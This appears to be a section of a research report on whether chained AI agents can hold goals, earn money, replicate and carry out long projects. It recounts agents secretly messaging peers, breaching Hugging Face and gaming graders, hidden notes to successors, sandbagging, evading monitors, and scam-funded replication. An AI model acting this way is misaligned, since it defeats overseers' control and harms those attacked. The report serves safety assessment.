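*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to the audience. In 2025 most of the money came from people who were watching the agents and could join the chat to prod and help them. In 2026 the chat was closed to humans, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also had less freedom to find donors. One of them, gemini-3-1-pro, wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026) that the organizers had forbidden unsolicited outreach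 to people.

The agents used their freedom poorly. They produced websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The two appeals suggest that an agent's income can depend more on public attention and the rules it works under than on its skill. They don't show that newer models are worse at raising money, because so much else changed between them. The money went to charities, so the agents couldn't reinvest it.

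### Agents told to pay their own way

A few people have given an agent some money and told it to cover its own running costs. The main evidence is the agents' own accounts, which nobody seems to have audited. In February 2026, an agent built on Claude received a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency, with instructions to pay its bills or eventually shut down. After 12 days it had earned nothing, according to *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026).

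Another agent, which blogs as samiopenlife, had spent $2,370 and earned $50 after 79 days. All five sources of income it tried failed within the first 40 days. One platform suspended the agent's account without giving a reason, another limited how much it could post, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected every bid it made. The simple model leaves out this kind of correlated loss, where sources of income fail at almost the same time.

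Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a more hopeful case, a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money, while one called Sami survived for five months by freelancing. Sami may be the same agent as samiopenlife. If so, its first 79 days cost $1,720 more than its starting money and earnings combined, so someone must have been adding money. It could have started to cover its costs later, but a company blog is weak evidence for that.

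None of these agents clearly earned enough to cover its costs. They lacked customers and accounts that stayed open. The quality of their work may no longer be the main obstacle, at least for the newest models. On the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work 41.3% of the time. If clients paid only for work they accepted, a $200 job would be worth taking as long as the attempt cost less than about $83.

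### Could AI systems sustain and copy themselves?

An AI system that earned more than its running costs could spend the surplus on computers to run more copies of itself. METR introduced the term *autonomous replication and adaptation* in 2023 for the abilities this would take, which include managing resources, avoiding shutdown and coping with new problems. In November 2024, METR published an analysis of the case in which no person controls the copies. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the analysis, METR found no decisive barrier to the AI population growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers.

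METR had expected money to be an obstacle but changed its mind when it considered crime. In business e-mail scams, fraudsters pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. METR calculated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could buy chips at retail or rent them through shell companies, and spread them over hidden sites that the authorities would struggle to find. The 5% was only an illustration. METR's researchers also disagreed about whether agents with only the minimum abilities would ever control more than 10,000 high-end chips. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR decided to prioritize testing general autonomy and adaptation over setting a separate threshold for this threat.

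A version of the scenario *AI 2027* that describes runaway replication has about 100,000 uncontrolled instances by November 2026, 70% of them working to earn income. At the $30 a day that samiopenlife spent, 100,000 instances would cost $1.1 billion a year, while $300 million from scams would support about 27,000 for a year. Copies that ran on their own hardware might cost less. November 2026 has passed with no public evidence of a population near that size, although such agents would have good reason to stay hidden.

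The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench to measure the necessary skills separately. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

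The Institute judged in that report that models were unlikely to manage this in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in sequence unnoticed. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time, although it could retry any step that failed without exposing it. These scores are more than a year old and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are better read as a minimum for current ability.

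More recent work looks at a setting where agents wouldn't need to earn money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk that agents used inside AI companies start running without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Such agents would already be inside a company that has the model's weights and pays for a large supply of chips. They would only have to keep their use of the chips from being noticed, whereas an agent on the open internet has to find customers and keep its accounts open, which no agent has yet clearly done for long.

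## Keeping one goal across episodes

A chain can have good notes, plenty of money and many instances and still achieve little if its episodes pursue different goals. Suppose the tool library wants a reservation page that stays simple enough for its oldest members. A model starts each episode with no memory of the earlier ones, so something has to restore that goal every time. The goal could come from the weights, if training has given the model a strong preference for simplicity, or from a prompt, a file or a librarian who types the request again.

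If a goal isn't in the model's weights, each episode also has to receive it through something like the scaffold's fixed prompt or the progress file, and then accept it. An agent that treats inherited notes as claims to check is safer from false notes, but it may also discount a goal recorded in them. Someone or something then has to notice when the work departs from the goal. If the goal is a simple interface, a test suite won't reveal the problem with confusing new buttons that all work. Episodes also need to resolve conflicting instructions in the same way. If the prompt asks for simplicity and a member's e-mail asks for ten new options, one episode may add the options and the next may remove them.

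These conditions are much easier to meet when a person has assigned the goal than when an AI pursues an *unassigned goal*, one that no user, developer or instruction gave it.

### Restating an assigned goal

When a goal is assigned, the scaffold can largely maintain it by putting the same instruction at the top of every episode. The AI then doesn't have to remember the goal between episodes or care about long-term outcomes. Each agent on the first Fermat proof only had to try to prove its own card, because the graph kept track of the whole theorem. The fixed prompt is also the safest place for prohibitions, because summaries often drop them.

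An agent may still read the instruction and depart from it because of other material in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this *goal drift* in a simulated investment fund. The agent managed the fund one quarter at a time and was instructed either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other. The agent then received stakeholder e-mails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal, but no order to switch.

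The drift score compares a run under pressure with an undisturbed run. If φ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into the right stocks, then

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{undisturbed}} - \phi_{\text{pressured}})$$

An agent that invests 80% correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models, all from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. The researchers then added a few sentences that called the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other, which nearly eliminated the drift.

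Strong wording helped less when the agent had to change course. In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a means to cutting emissions later, and recognize for itself when to switch. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest cases, though, it failed to sell a few wrong stocks it already held. Every model was worse at selling old holdings than at buying the right new ones. A long software project could have a similar problem if its agents build new features to the current specification but leave in place old ones that no longer fit it.

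Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for the drift. If the agents were losing track of a distant instruction, a long stretch of meaningless text should have had the same effect as the first phase, but it caused much less drift. When the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of these replies. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their past behaviour. This conclusion is tentative, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. If it is right, a fresh episode with a restated goal and no transcript should drift less than one long episode, because the agent would have no earlier pattern to copy.

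### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Its score is, in effect, the share of the fund in the wrong stocks at a given time, so an agent that drifts can return to zero. Under the original pressure, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero for 30 quarters, apart from small fluctuations.

The researchers then had each newer model spend ten quarters continuing a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the history was longer and included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so.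 Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings.

So a model that passes a drift test on its own may still fail when it takes over another model's work. The experiment was a harsh version of a handoff, though. The successors received a full transcript of bad decisions, whereas a new episode in most scaffolds gets files and notes, and they took over from a much weaker model. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

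Drift also depended on the setting. In a second simulation, the agent ordered a hospital emergency queue with instructions to put insured patients first, while events and messages pushed it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a fund.

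Some apparent drift was probably ambiguity in the prompt. GPT-5-mini fell short of the assigned goal when the prompt did not specify that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but followed the goal consistently when the prompt did.

Menon and colleagues also tested how models respond to conflicting instructions. The system prompt, written by the agent's operator, asked for profit, and a user message immediately afterwards asked for lower emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user. In another test, the researchers changed the system prompt after 15 quarters. Gemini switched to the new goal immediately, but Qwen3-235B and standard Sonnet 4.5 continued with the old one.

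How closely a model followed the system prompt was therefore a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift. Different models in a chain may also resolve conflicts between sources differently, so the chain's designer has to state which source takes priority and test whether each model complies.

### Whether failures become less consistent on longer tasks

An agent that fails at a long task might be pursuing the wrong goal in the same way every time, or it might do something different on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these cases by running each task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing the error into two parts:

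$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between runs. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For a coding task, they recorded which tests the agent's code passed. If it passes a test with probability *q*, the error is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)², and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the incoherence (variance divided by error) is *q*. A test that the agent always fails has an incoherence of zero, and one that it fails a tenth of the time has an incoherence of 0.9. High incoherence on a coding task therefore means that most of the agent's failures are on tests that it sometimes passes.

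Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because those tasks are also harder, the researchers compared each model's answers to the same science question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were considerably less consistent. The researchers found the same pattern in software repair when they split the attempts by number of actions.

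Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In a simplified experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the target sooner than they learned to approach it steadily. The researchers infer that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

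That inference goes well beyond the measurements, which describe how consistent the results are. Results are only loose evidence about aims. An agent that can't solve a problem fails every time, which counts as bias even if its goal is exactly right. An agent with a fixed hidden aim might act on it only when nobody seems to be watching, which would look like variance. The tasks also had clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would come to dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong thing more reliably.

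The findings are more useful for judging what a chain can correct. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't reset the world and try again. A chain with saved files can, at least for reversible work, and its checks and repeated instructions also correct random departures from the assigned goal. An unassigned goal gets no such outside correction. If one episode forgets it, no test fails and no manager complains, so the AI instances would have to correct one another.

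### Goals that reach beyond the training episode

A goal that no one assigned to the model can last through a chain of episodes only if it concerns more than the current one. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how a model might acquire such a goal and whether AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later.

Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, a natural unit such as one game or one conversation, from the *incentivized episode*, the span over which training adds up rewards. A *beyond-episode goal* concerns what happens after the incentivized episode ends.

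If training rewards a model only for single runs, it gives the model no incentive to help the next run. If the rewards cover ten runs joined by notes, training favours a model that makes sacrifices in the first run to benefit the tenth. The model's goal is still within the episode in Carlsmith's sense, because the episode now spans all ten runs. This goal doesn't commit the model to anything after the tenth run, though a habit of planning across ten runs might well extend to the eleventh.

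A beyond-episode goal could arise in two ways. A model might acquire one simply because many goals have no natural time limit. For example, a model that learns to want well-maintained software has no obvious reason to stop wanting it when an episode ends. Training might also produce such a goal because it improves performance. A model that wants something in the distant future has a reason to score well now, so that it keeps its influence and developers don't change its goals. Many different long-term goals would provide this motive, which Carlsmith sees as a reason for concern.

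There are also reasons to doubt that a model would keep one goal across episodes. Training penalizes a model whenever it gives up reward within the episode for a later benefit, and developers can create situations that tempt it to do so. A model that only wants reward on the current episode could also cheat in serious ways without leaving anything for its successors. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that short-sighted motives could give way to a more ambitious goal during deployment, which one instance could then pass to others through memory or shared context.

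### A disposition in the weights or an aim in the notes

Copies of a model can share an unassigned goal through their weights. Each new episode then starts with the goal, without earlier episodes having to pass it on, and deleting notes doesn't remove it. But sharing a goal doesn't give the instances a shared plan, because a new instance may start without information about what earlier ones did to pursue the goal. It then has to find notes, work out what a copy of itself would have done, or start again. A goal that affects every episode should also show up when developers test the model, unless the model recognizes tests and hides the goal.

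The other route starts with an aim that appears only rarely. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a hypothetical example. In some contexts, an AI notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something small about this and moves on. Occasionally it leaves a prominent note in a memory bank that people can't read, which makes later instances care more about the issue. After many such notes, instances could care enough to secretly try to influence how the developer trains its next model.

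Mallen's central argument is that selection favors long-term aims. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to recruit others, because later instances can continue its work, while an instance with a passing preference has no such reason. Among aims that arise by chance, the long-term ones are therefore the most likely to spread, and many of those are dangerous.

A simple model borrowed from epidemics shows what this would take. Suppose that *m* later episodes read the note left by an episode with the aim, and each reader adopts the aim and leaves a similar note with probability *a*. The average number of new adopters per adopter is

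$$R = m\,a$$

If 50 episodes read each note and 1% of readers adopt the aim, *R* is 0.5, and the aim reaches only two episodes on average, including the first, before it dies out. If 3% adopt it, *R* is 1.5 and the aim can spread without limit, although an aim that starts in one episode still dies out about 41% of the time. Filtering out half of the notes would cut *R* to 0.75 and end the spread, so a monitor doesn't have to be perfect. The model treats *m* and *a* as fixed, but an agent that wants its aim to spread would try to reach more readers, persuade them better and avoid the filter.

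In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen argues that such spread is the most plausible way for near-future AIs to become consistently hostile to their developers. One reason is that testing can easily miss a rare aim. If an aim appears once in 100,000 episodes, an audit of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while a deployment of ten million would produce it about 100 times. The AI doesn't have to deceive the auditors, because the aim hasn't yet appeared when they test it.

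Mallen still considered the danger quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were unreliable and poor at long-term planning and stealth. The aim also persists only if successors adopt it without being predisposed to it by their weights, and a well-behaved successor might ignore the note or report it. Developers can keep memory in readable text, split it into separate banks, delete it periodically, or use a copy of the model without access to the memory to check the copies that use it. Most of these measures reduce the continuity that makes memory useful.

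Mallen also checked whether AI companies' safety documents covered this risk for particular models. The documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5 did not. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos did, and it relied partly on the judgment that the model was not careful or strategic enough to spread an aim unnoticed. Mallen largely agreed but expected that judgment to stop being true as models improve.

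### Notes to successors in tests and real incidents

An early version of Claude Opus 4 gave one of the first examples of a model trying to influence its successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) assessed the model's alignment in detail, and *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes findings from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found cases of the early version leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. The prompts had invited that kind of reasoning, and Apollo judged that the attempts would probably not have worked. The finding shows that the model could think of leaving such notes, but not that it had a lasting aim of its own or that any successor would have accepted one.

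The incidents of summer 2026 provide evidence about successors. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the program that would score them.

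Most newcomers accepted the group's project quickly. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined in. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because the next step seemed unauthorized, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead it had no authority to give. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

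The agents' habits seem to have persisted through both the weights and the message board. OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt the affected software in early July, and within days agents of the same kind had created another. The tendency to look for collaborators had survived in the weights, and OpenAI thinks it came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. More detailed habits spread through the board. METR describes how one agent invented a personal mailbox and others copied it, although an earlier agent had apparently had the same idea independently.

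In a later evaluation, OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and scaffold of its public product. A disposition in the weights may therefore strongly affect behavior in one setting and barely affect it in another.

In a second incident that month, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. According to *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, one agent's improper goals in this incident also persisted through several compactions, possibly because the summaries carried false assumptions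 forward.

These cases show that models can pass improper aims to one another and that successors often accept them. They are weaker evidence for the long-term aims that worry Carlsmith and Mallen. In both incidents, the agents were trying to pass an assigned test by forbidden means. AISI also can't say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Nobody has publicly documented an unassigned goal that began in one instance, spread through memory and lasted for months.

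Researchers have begun giving models a record in which an earlier agent has already behaved badly, to see whether they continue, correct or ignore the misconduct. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* reports preliminary results in which leading models sometimes continue it. Models can increasingly tell when their history is made up, which weakens the method, and a model may also just be playing along with an established role. The post proposes similar tests for compaction summaries, memory files and code repositories, including tests of how many compactions an improper aim survives.

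### Whether a group can pursue a plan that no member holds

All of this assumes that the individual instances have the goal, but a group might also pursue something none of its members wants. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can be an agent if it forms beliefs and goals, acts on them, and corrects itself when they conflict. They also argue that its judgments can't always be a tally of its members' judgments.

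Suppose the tool library's scaffold prompts three instances to judge whether to lend a ladder. The rule is to lend it only if the member has paid, the ladder is safe and nobody else has booked it.

| | Has the member paid? | Is the ladder safe? | Is it free? | Lend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instance 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Instance 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
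| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the scaffold has the instances vote on each of the first three questions and then applies the rule, it lends the ladder, even though all three instances would refuse. If they also vote on the last question, the group's answers contradict each other. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives each member equal weight and treats every question in the same way. To be consistent, a group therefore has to let some of its judgments differ from what its members think.

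A single decision that no member supports is far from a plan. To carry out a plan, something has to notice when one route is blocked and choose another that serves the same goal. In the first Fermat run, no agent saw the whole proof, and the graph showed what remained to be done. But people had chosen the theorem, and every agent could read what the project was for. To pursue a goal that no instance knew about, a group would need rules that produced it as a by-product. For example, a scaffold might tell one agent to keep the accounts funded, another to find new clubs, and a third never to let a paying service lapse. Together they could behave like a business trying to grow, although each was only doing its own job.

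Firms are the natural comparison because they outlast their staff, and most employees see only a small part of what the firm does. Pay gives newcomers a reason to carry on the work whether or not they care about its purpose, and contracts and accounts preserve commitments that nobody remembers making. Prompts, files and checks play much the same roles in a scaffold with an assigned goal. In most firms, however, some people at the top know the plan and revise it when it fails. Outcomes that nobody intends, such as pollution from many separate decisions, usually happen without anyone working around obstacles to reach them.

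The comparison is weaker still for a group with a secret aim, because it has no payroll or courts to hold it together. It would have to rely on persuasion or on dispositions its members already share. Copies of one model may agree more readily than employees do, and fewer of them may object to a bad plan, but they also tend to have the same blind spots.

The agents on the message board had some of the structure of a firm. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. The agents had conventions for claiming shared resources and for vetoing an action, though they sometimes ignored them and interfered with one another's work. The coordinators knew what they were trying to do, and most participants could read about it on the board. The work on Hugging Face fell sharply when many runs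 ended on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, though the lack of useful results also contributed. The next day another agent began coordinating the board's remaining work, so the group could replace a leader to some extent, at least while the messages were still there for a successor to read.

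## Whether short episodes rule out a catastrophic project

The agents on OpenAI's message board kept an improper project going for days. A project able to kill very large numbers of people would take skilled humans months or years. One argument for thinking that AI can't yet carry out such a project rests on length alone:

1. An AI completes only tasks up to a certain length.
2. A catastrophic project is far longer than that.
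3. So the AI can't carry out a catastrophic project.

The conclusion that short episodes rule out a catastrophic project depends on the unstated premise that no one can build the project from shorter tasks, with files, notes or money carrying its state from one task to the next. If the argument worked without that premise, it would also prove that copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could not have written a C compiler, since a programmer might need hundreds of days to write one.

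The earlier arithmetic shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose a project would take one skilled person 4,000 hours, or about two years, and an agent has a 40-hour horizon.

| Arrangement of the 4,000-hour project | Chance that the whole is good |
|---|---|
| One run, constant hazard | Practically zero |
| One run, Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 | 1 in 59,000 |
| One run, METR's curve with β = 0.86 | 1.9% |
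| 100 checked pieces, 5% of bad work passes | 0.8% |
| 100 checked pieces, 1% of bad work passes | 37% |
| 100 checked pieces, 0.1% of bad work passes | 90% |

The one-run figures differ so much because nobody has data on tasks a hundred times as long as the horizon. When work is checked, the result depends mostly on how much bad work gets past the checks. The missing premise is therefore largely a claim about feedback. It is plausible for a project whose pieces are hard to check, but false for one with near-perfect tests, provided the agent can do every piece.

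### How evaluators have used limited autonomy

Evaluators have relied on a more careful version of the argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe was very low, though not fully negligible. One of the main reasons was that the model was unreliable on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.

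METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, but noted that Anthropic had not tested very expensive scaffolds. Voting over 1,000 samples, for example, might make Opus 4 reliable on software tasks of an hour or more. METR didn't think this would change the conclusion, because such scaffolds were impractical and sabotage would take far longer than an hour. This is a good answer to the missing premise as long as the gap is large. Chaining may extend what a model can do several times over, but the gap was much larger than that.

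In November 2025, METR applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Assuming that OpenAI's horizons would grow at the fast end of the plausible range, METR projected a worst case of about 13.5 hours by April 2026. It expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to stay below 20 hours. It then asked whether a 20-hour horizon would be enough for AI to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or to acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. METR regards both as precursors to an AI takeover.

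METR judged 20 hours too short for both a tenfold speed-up and an AI running independently. A tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation of engineering, because reviewing and correcting an AI's code can take a person more than a tenth as long as writing it. An AI trying to run independently would have to evade police and fraud-prevention teams, which requires much more reliability than a benchmark does. METR had also seen agents solve hour-long coding tasks but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

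METR also tried two scaffolds that could compact their history, and both seemed to do worse than its usual one, so the simplest form of chaining showed no benefit on these tasks. But METR had spent more effort refining its own scaffold, and it picks tasks that don't split easily, so the result is weak evidence about projects that a planner can divide.

The time horizon has since reached about a working week, twice the 20 hours that METR considered safe. The 2025 assurance therefore no longer applies, though METR never said what horizon would be dangerous, so passing 20 hours doesn't show that AI has become dangerous. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing their source code, work that would take people weeks.

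The same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. More episodes of the same model might repeat these failures of judgment.

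In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions.

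A few weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public evidence. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The evaluators' case in late 2026 is therefore still about limited capability, but more about robustness than length. METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security measures. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

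### Why a system might do what none of its parts can

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early argument that a system can be more capable than its parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed picturing very advanced AI as *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each perform some kind of task, and objected to the usual picture of a single mind pursuing a goal.

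His reasoning is clearest in the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). He argues that the research and development that produces AI systems consists of tasks that AI can automate. Automating them speeds up the development of further services, including services that do research. On this view, the collection of services eventually covers every human task, although no single service has to be general. If a project requires something that no existing service can do, the system develops a new one, so the limits of one service don't limit the whole system.

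In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defined a *t-AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t*. A one-minute AGI can answer questions about a short text, a one-day AGI can develop a new app, and a one-month AGI can carry out medium-term plans such as founding a startup. A one-year AGI beats people at basically everything. Ngo wrote that people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into subtasks that don't require the full context.

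Ngo's claim and Claude's formalization of Fermat's theorem give only limited support for composition. Ngo's claim is about joining pieces up to a year long, and he considered coherence over time a very difficult problem. It doesn't follow that someone can build a year's work from week-long pieces. In the formalization, the agents started from a published proof, whereas in some fields finding the right way to divide the problem is most of the work.

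One commenter described spending a month or two designing an unusual laser sensor and developing many concepts specific to it. By the end, the commenter could immediately see how a change to the laser would affect the rest of the design. Ngo agreed that such a project would need a one-month AGI, and the commenter thought the project would always be beyond language models. Neither suggested dividing the work into hour-long tasks.

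*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, which is that general capability may first appear in groups of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and access to different tools. Evaluators who test each agent separately could then miss what the group can do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. The hypothesis is a reason to test groups, but not evidence that a group of weak agents has become generally capable.

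An intermediate view is that chaining works well when a project divides cleanly into pieces a machine can check, and poorly otherwise. Most of the completed projects fit this view, though the Navier–Stokes agents worked for days without a formal check at each step.

### How a harmful project differs from a compiler

A harmful project may have several features that make chaining harder, starting with opponents who react. Lean's rules stay the same however close an agent comes to a proof, but people who discover a harmful project will try to stop it. The arithmetic of checked pieces assumes that finished pieces stay finished, and opponents can undo them. If agents finish *c* pieces a week and opponents undo a fraction *u* of all finished pieces each week, the number in place levels off at

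$$\frac{c}{u}$$

If agents finish five pieces of a project each week and opponents undo a tenth of all finished pieces each week, the total levels off at 50, so a project that needs 100 would never be complete. Agents that worked more than twice as fast could complete it. Faster models and more instances could therefore overcome slow opponents, while a fast response could stop a project that would succeed unopposed.

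Some steps may also allow only one attempt, because they are irreversible or because a failure would reveal the project. If five such steps each had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed 33% of the time. Rehearsal helps only if it resembles the real situation, and an agent with sparse feedback has little way of knowing whether it does. Sparse feedback also weakens every check. If half of all bad work passed the checker, the 4,000-hour project would have almost no chance of success.

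Secrecy conflicts with the methods that make chains reliable. A project would have an even chance of staying hidden over 10,000 episodes only if the chance of exposure in each one were below about 1 in 14,000. Retries reduce errors but add episodes, and votes and outside checkers add more. Hiding the purpose from the agents doing the work can also make them perform worse. In the coding experiments, instances working at the same time did far worse when they didn't know each other's assignments. But an agent that knows the purpose may refuse the work or report it.

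These features make the missing premise more plausible for a harmful project than for a compiler, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers can't safely test whether such a project would succeed, and METR's view of adversarial conditions is an expert judgment, not a measurement. Even if any one project is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does rises as more people or systems try. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give about a 63% chance of at least one success, although early failures would probably alert defenders.

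An AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without a long project of its own. Bowman and colleagues considered nine ways sabotage could set up the conditions for a later disaster. One was broad *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, on safety research. A model could do this within a single episode and repeat it in thousands of others without passing information between them, so keeping episodes short offers little protection. The harm would be indirect, since people would still have to rely on the bad research when building or using a more dangerous system.

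### Where the goal is in a composed system

If every episode is narrow, it may be unclear what keeps the project directed at its goal. It could be the model's weights, the scaffold's standing instructions, notes passed from one instance to the next, or a person directing the work. Replacing or removing one of these can help show which it is. If the project continues with another company's model, the original weights were not essential. If a new instance resumes the project after someone deletes the notes and instructions, the weights probably contain the goal. If the work stops when a person stops directing it, that person was supplying the goal.

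In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' tendency to collaborate was in the weights, but how readily they broke into other systems depended heavily on their instructions and scaffold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) allows for such differences by separating *pervasive* misalignment from *context-dependent* misalignment. It judges undetected severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but acknowledges that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

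A long project meets obstacles, and something has to keep steering around them, but in a composed system this need not be the model. That matters for the common claim that an AI catastrophe would require strongly goal-directed AI, which is plausible because long projects need such steering. Drexler treats agents as one class of service among many, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Comprehensive AI services*).

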